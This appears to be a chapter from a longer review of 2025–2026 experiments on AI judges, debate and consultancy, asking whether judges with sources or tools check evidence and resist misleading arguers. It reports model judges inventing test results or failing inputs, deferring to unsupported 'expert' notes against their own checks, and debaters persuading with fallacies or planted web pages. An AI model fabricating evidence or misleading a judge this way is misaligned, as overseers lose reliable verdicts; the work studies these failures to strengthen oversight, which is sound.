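A judge with the whole source, or with tools to find and test evidence, doesn't have to choose a few claims to check. Recent experiments show that such access can make a model's verdicts much more accurate, but none included an arguer trying to mislead the judge.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had the same models judge text with and without its source material. In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price range of $100–$300 per square foot and marked the reply as wrong.

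On a collection of fact-checking tests, three judges scored 57–59% without the source document and 78–80% with it. Each score averages the share of faulty texts the judge flagged and the share of sound texts it left alone, so guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the source was far below the worst score with it, because even a more capable judge can't detect a contradiction with a document it hasn't seen.

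Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its work after reading a judge's criticism. On a test of following instructions, the model's first attempts met 84% of the requirements. After criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, its revisions met 70%, so it must have spoiled at least a sixth of what it had got right. Simply asking the model to revise raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it a program's accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. The loss of correct work after unfounded criticism is the closest parallel to a harmful switch in these experiments. The model might have avoided it if it could have required a confirmed failure before changing anything.

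Tools can supply evidence that nobody has handed to the judge. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave model judges web search and the ability to run code. The judges compared pairs of answers. For long factual answers, the system worked in four steps:

1. It split each answer into separate factual claims.
2. It rewrote each claim so that it made sense by itself.
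3. It searched the web and had a language model decide whether the results supported the claim.
4. It gave the findings for both answers to a model, which chose the better answer.

The researchers inserted errors into one answer of each pair, so they knew which was better. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. That prompt told the judge, among other things, to write its own answer for comparison. Better instructions alone therefore produced much of the improvement that tools gave with the simple prompt, possibly in part by getting the judge to answer first. Across the factual, coding and mathematical tests, tools helped in many cases but not all.

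The fact-checking tool also relied on the model's reading of the web pages its search returned, and did not separately test whether those pages were accurate. An arguer who could publish a convincing but inaccurate page, or knew of one, might defeat the check while describing the page accurately.

People with access to sources don't necessarily do better. Recchia and colleagues' participants searched the web but did no better than GPT-4 alone. Even when judges can get the right evidence, they may not use it well.

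### Relevance, reliability and coverage

Evidence can protect a correct answer only if it is relevant to the choice between the answers, the judge can check it reliably, and the available sources cover the point in dispute.

True statements alone are not enough to prevent wrong switches. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about which suspect committed the crime in a detective story. They told both debaters to keep to the facts of the story but let them interpret those facts differently. They then rewrote one side's later speeches to use tactics such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, and left the other side's speeches unchanged.

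Each of 369 people who hadn't read the story judged one debate. The tactics shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. Still, even with instructions to keep to true facts, debaters could influence judges in ways unrelated to who was guilty.

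A judge can test relevance by asking whether it would expect to see the same evidence if the arguer were wrong. In the debate about the blockade, the lost tin supply fails this test because it fits both answers. The judge could better ask about something on which the two answers differ, such as whether the Compact's iron output had overtaken its old bronze output. Irrelevant material can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document, the judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

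An unreliable check weakens even very good evidence. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, arguers could find genuine evidence for 80% of true answers and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 16. Now suppose that arguers without genuine evidence submit a fake, and that the check gives the wrong result 10% of the time for genuine and fake evidence alike. Evidence would then pass for 74% of true answers and 14% of false ones:

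- **True answers:** 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74
- **False answers:** 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio falls to about 5.3. A judge that is 90% sure of its answer needs a ratio above 9, so it should no longer switch when the evidence passes the check. The check would have to be wrong less than about 4% of the time to justify switching. Requiring the evidence to pass two checks would raise the ratio to 13, but only if the checks' errors were independent. A model asked twice may make the same mistake both times.

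How much evidence a judge can check depends on what it can access as well as how much it can read. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests ways of detecting invented legal citations, identifies access to information as a limit on checking, however capable the model is. The official database of American federal court records charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. The large free collections are incomplete and don't show whether a later decision has overruled a case. Failing to find a case in one of them is therefore only weak evidence that the case doesn't exist, and finding it doesn't prove that it is still good law.

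Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. But someone has to select that 11%, and if the arguer does it, the judge is in the same position as the people who questioned consultants about a story they couldn't read.

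## Do judges check the evidence they are given?

Judges often don't check evidence they could check, and some check it but still adopt an answer it contradicts. When models judged code and logic puzzles, the more capable judges nearly always did some checking of their own, while weaker ones checked less after a critic gave an opinion. Model judges with tools for inspecting the evidence gave up 11–38% of their correct verdicts after reading one sentence about what an expert believed. People who use AI systems rarely open the sources those systems cite.

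In the experiments with verified quotations, software checked the quotations and the judge only had to notice the mark. A judge that must check evidence itself may skip the check, do it badly or ignore the result.

### What judges do with an objection

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges everything they needed to check an answer. The study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one grid of colored cells turns into another. A stronger model answered each problem, and a weaker judge, shown both the problem and the answer, decided whether the answer was correct. Hidden tests or the puzzle's solution showed whether the judge was right. The judges couldn't run the programs, so they had to trace the code by reasoning.

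In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model, the critic, read the answer and argued for or against it, depending on whether it agreed. Neither copy had to defend an assigned answer, unlike the consultants and debaters in most of the earlier experiments.

The results are in macro-F1, which gives a judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers equal weight. For right answers, F1 is

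**F1 = 2 × right answers approved / (2 × right answers approved + wrong answers approved + right answers rejected)**

F1 for wrong answers uses the same formula with approval and rejection swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 85% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 43%. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more willing to approve everything, which can raise their accuracy.

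The last two columns show how often judges did checking of their own when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
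| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Of the five differences, only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. The published error rates imply that the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved 61% of wrong programs in consultancy and 33% in debate, while rejecting about 5% of right ones in both.

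In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%. When it saw the critic's opening statement without the later speeches, it checked in only 16% of its correct verdicts. Claude Opus produced these figures by answering a fixed set of questions about each transcript, and no person verified its labels. The margin of error from sampling is roughly 10 to 13 percentage points, much smaller than the gpt-oss judge's fall.

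It's harder to say that the lack of checking caused the failures. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better, or barely better, than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a careful judge had little to gain from the critic's help. The successful pairs also contained the more capable models, and five pairs are too few to separate these explanations. The judges in the successful pairs matched their critics' macro-F1 to within three points, but they could have done that by copying the critic, so the transcripts are the only evidence that they were checking.

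Copying the critic would be risky with code, because critics objected to correct programs on 3–11% of problems. On the puzzles, they objected to correct answers less than 2% of the time. A critic can misread a program and convincingly describe it failing, and a judge that can't run the program may believe the critic. In one example, the critic left a step out of its trace of a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the other debater pointed out the missing step.

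### A completed check and an invented one

One programming problem asks for a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The submitted program treated a total as too small only if it was less than the number of nodes, *n*. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. The program was therefore wrong and passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests.

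Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs from the problem and one trivial case, found nothing wrong, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum total was higher than the program assumed. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, then tried a case that neither debater had tested, with three nodes and a total of 3. A tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, from subtrees of sizes 3, 1 and 1, so the program should have rejected the input. The judge changed its verdict to "incorrect".

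In a second problem, the program printed 4 when the input *n* was 0, though the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this case but mistakenly said the program would print 0. In a table of checks, the gpt-oss judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and would print 1. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The critic's objection was correct, and the judge could have confirmed it by running the program once. Instead, the judge described a test without carrying it out. An overseer who saw only the table might have thought the judge was careful.

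Judges can also check the wrong thing. In one puzzle, a consultant claimed that the solution was four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. Claude Opus 4.5 compared rows of the proposed answer with this rule, found that they matched, and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's examples broke the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on that example. In at least 89% of the cases where a wrong puzzle answer was approved, the judge checked the answer against the arguer's rule without properly testing the rule itself.

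### Telling the judge to be skeptical

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' main experiment were already instructed to be skeptical. The prompt for code told them to trace the program themselves and treat the answer's defender as biased. It also told them to reject a program only if they had a specific input on which it failed, and to lean toward approval when in doubt.

These instructions sometimes led a judge to invent the failing input it was supposed to find. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters had described its workings accurately. The Qwen3.5-35B judge nevertheless claimed that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line above it prevented this. The judge then produced two contradictory traces of the same example and rejected the program. Its error came from trying to follow an instruction to check, not from a debater's argument.

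In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed the judge's skeptical instructions. Its macro-F1 rose from 66% to 75% when it saw only the program and from 69% to 77% in consultancy, but only from 83% to 85% in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 7. The researchers say the skeptical instructions had made the judge reject many more correct answers while barely increasing the share of its approvals that were correct.

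That can't be the whole explanation, given their other figures. In consultancy, the judge with the skeptical prompt wrongly rejected a program on only 3.5% of problems and wrongly approved one on 16%. Eliminating all the wrong rejections would have raised its macro-F1 to about 73%, not 77%. The prompt must also have made the judge approve more wrong programs, perhaps by demanding proof before a rejection and favoring approval in cases of doubt.

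The effect also depended on the model. A larger Qwen judge scored about the same with either prompt, while the gpt-oss judge scored 2 to 7 points lower without the skeptical instructions. Some of that drop came from verdicts in a format that the researchers' software couldn't read.

### Judges that check and then defer

A judge with tools can run a program instead of imagining what it would do. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four model judges that could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web, depending on the task. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a job, such as fixing a bug or reorganizing files. The researchers knew the right verdict from automatic tests or other checks independent of the judge.

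Each judge first assessed an item three times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. It then assessed the item three more times without seeing its earlier verdict. This time, an added sentence said, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict.

The table shows the results for about 980 items per judge. The two switch rates are calculated from the published counts.

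| Judge | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts fixed | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if the note opposes every verdict | Accuracy if it opposes only correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 50.5% |

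The most accurate judge became the least accurate when an opponent attacked only its correct verdicts. This is the worst case, because it assumes the opponent knows which verdicts are correct. A mistaken note left in the prompt by accident would do less damage, since it would sometimes contradict a wrong verdict. When the note opposed every verdict, Opus still lost 14 percentage points of accuracy, while Sonnet's accuracy barely changed because it corrected almost as many verdicts as it got newly wrong.

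In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 were there and marked the work as passed with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed them all again and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then marked the work as failed, explaining that it was deferring to the expert.

Three people independently classified 97 harmful switches and attributed 73% to deference after the judge had reached the right conclusion. In 18%, the judge had investigated less thoroughly than before, and in 9% it had invented evidence or a requirement. So the judge had usually checked the evidence but didn't use the result.

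The two Claude judges were more likely to change their verdicts when they took more steps to investigate, although the correlation was weak and harder items may have required more steps. The two open models were less likely to change theirs when they took more steps. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may resist persuasion better on tasks that tests can settle, such as fixing bugs. That fits Sonnet, which lost only 3% of its correct verdicts on the bug-fixing tasks, but Opus lost 37% and gpt-oss 36%. Sonnet may also have favored those solutions because the same model had written them.

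A follow-up varied the wording of the note given to Sonnet, which had to mark which of seven or nine kinds of error a piece of failed work contained. When the note claimed that an expert had found every kind, Sonnet marked 46–65% of the errors it had previously left unmarked. When the note instead asked Sonnet to check for the same errors, it marked 22–24%. Confident wording also had more influence than hedged wording, and notes attributed to an expert had more influence than notes attributed to another language model. In the original pass-or-fail test, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still changed about 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert.

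Sometimes the note prompted a useful check. One agent had claimed a film appeared on a director's published list of favorites, but the web page was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With it, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't listed, and correctly failed the work. About a third of the helpful switches came from a new check like this. In the others, the judge either reinterpreted evidence it already had or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

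### Attempts to stop the deference

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- **A warning** said that any earlier review might be unreliable or hostile, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion.
- **A checklist** made the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. It could pass the work only if it had evidence for every requirement.
- **A set of guidelines**, drawn from the judge's past runs, told it among other things to verify claims and ignore stated verdicts.
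- **An audit** reviewed each failing verdict without using tools, and overturned it if it cited no specific observed failure.

The last column applies the accounting formula to a judge that starts at 75% accuracy and meets an opposing note on every item.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 points |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −1 point |
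| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −7 points |
| Guidelines | 8% | 13% | −3 points |
| Audit | 16% | 29% | −5 points |

The starting rates differ somewhat from Sonnet's in the main experiment. The one-line warning worked best, but mostly by raising the judge's threshold for switching, as many of the instructions to hold firm did. The judge's *d′* was about 0.5 with the warning and 0.4 without it, so it was hardly better at telling when the note was right. The warning also named the kind of influence the judge was about to meet, and Brown and colleagues expect a warning written without that knowledge to do worse.

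The checklist required evidence, yet it saved few correct verdicts and lost many corrections. One likely reason is that it required evidence only for passing the work, so a judge could agree with a negative note by declaring one requirement unmet without evidence. The audit covered only failing verdicts and had a similar gap, because a judge could cite a real but trivial observation as the failure. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, called a few of the placements debatable, and failed the work for that reason.

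### How often people open the sources

People also leave most sources unopened. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that about 18% of their searches produced an AI-written summary. The users clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

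Most of these searches probably involved nothing worth verifying, so 1% is a poor estimate of what a judge would do with a disputed answer. Checking rates were higher in a user study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), but still below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12%. Users were generally satisfied with the answers, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

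Surveys may overstate how often people check sources because people answer from memory. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 48% of employees said they clicked on the sources in a workplace AI tool sometimes or often, and 52% said rarely or never.

Convenience seems to affect whether people check. Chatbot users hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests they prefer a quick preview to opening a page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that how a system presents its sources strongly affects whether people verify them. Doubt may matter too, since people in the face-matching experiments seemed to ask for extra information mainly when they already distrusted the AI's verdict. A judge convinced by a false argument would have no such doubt to prompt a check.

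Showing people sources can do harm if they don't open them. *When Should I Trust This?* describes an earlier experiment in which showing sources made people more confident in their own responses and seemed to make the AI's answer more credible. Checking the sources helped people tell when they could rely on the answer, but they still relied on it too often. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers showed that opening a page isn't enough if the reader is looking for confirmation.

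### No switch without a completed check

One possible rule would let a judge change its answer only after completing a check that contradicted that answer. The failures in these experiments show what such a rule would need.

Evidence that a check took place has to come from something other than the judge's own account. The judge in the *n* = 0 case could describe a test it had never run, but it couldn't have faked a log of the program's output. A record that a human judge had a page open is weaker evidence, because the person may not have read or understood the relevant passage.

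The check must also be able to come out either way. A judge that compares an answer with the arguer's own rule will find a match whether or not the rule is right. Before checking, the judge should decide which result would support its prior answer and which would count against it.

The judge then has to base its verdict on the result of the check. Sonnet finished checking the 200 records and switched its answer anyway, so a rule that only required a check would have allowed the mistake. A program could enforce the link between result and verdict by recording the judge's earlier answer and blocking any change unless a logged result contradicted that answer.

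Elasky and colleagues' skeptical prompt included part of this rule: the judge had to give a failing input before rejecting, but it could trace that input by reasoning alone. Brown and colleagues' checklist applied only to passing verdicts, and their audit only to failing ones. Neither team tested the full rule with a program enforcing it.

Their data allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. After seeing the expert's note, the four judges together switched 730 correct verdicts to wrong ones and corrected 477 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. If the rule blocked every harmful switch except those based on invented evidence, and allowed only the helpful switches that came from a new check, about 66 harmful switches and 157 helpful ones would remain by the human classification, and accuracy would rise by about 2 points. The automated classification found invented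 evidence three times as often, which would leave about 196 harmful switches and lower accuracy by 1 point. These classifications come from samples that may not represent all the switches, and judges might behave differently under the rule. Comparing each claim with the log could also stop some of the invented evidence.

The rule would block more helpful switches where few checks are possible. In this estimate, it blocks two thirds of them because the judge had found nothing new, including some in which the judge had correctly reinterpreted what it already knew. On a question that no document or test can settle, the judge would keep its prior answer every time.
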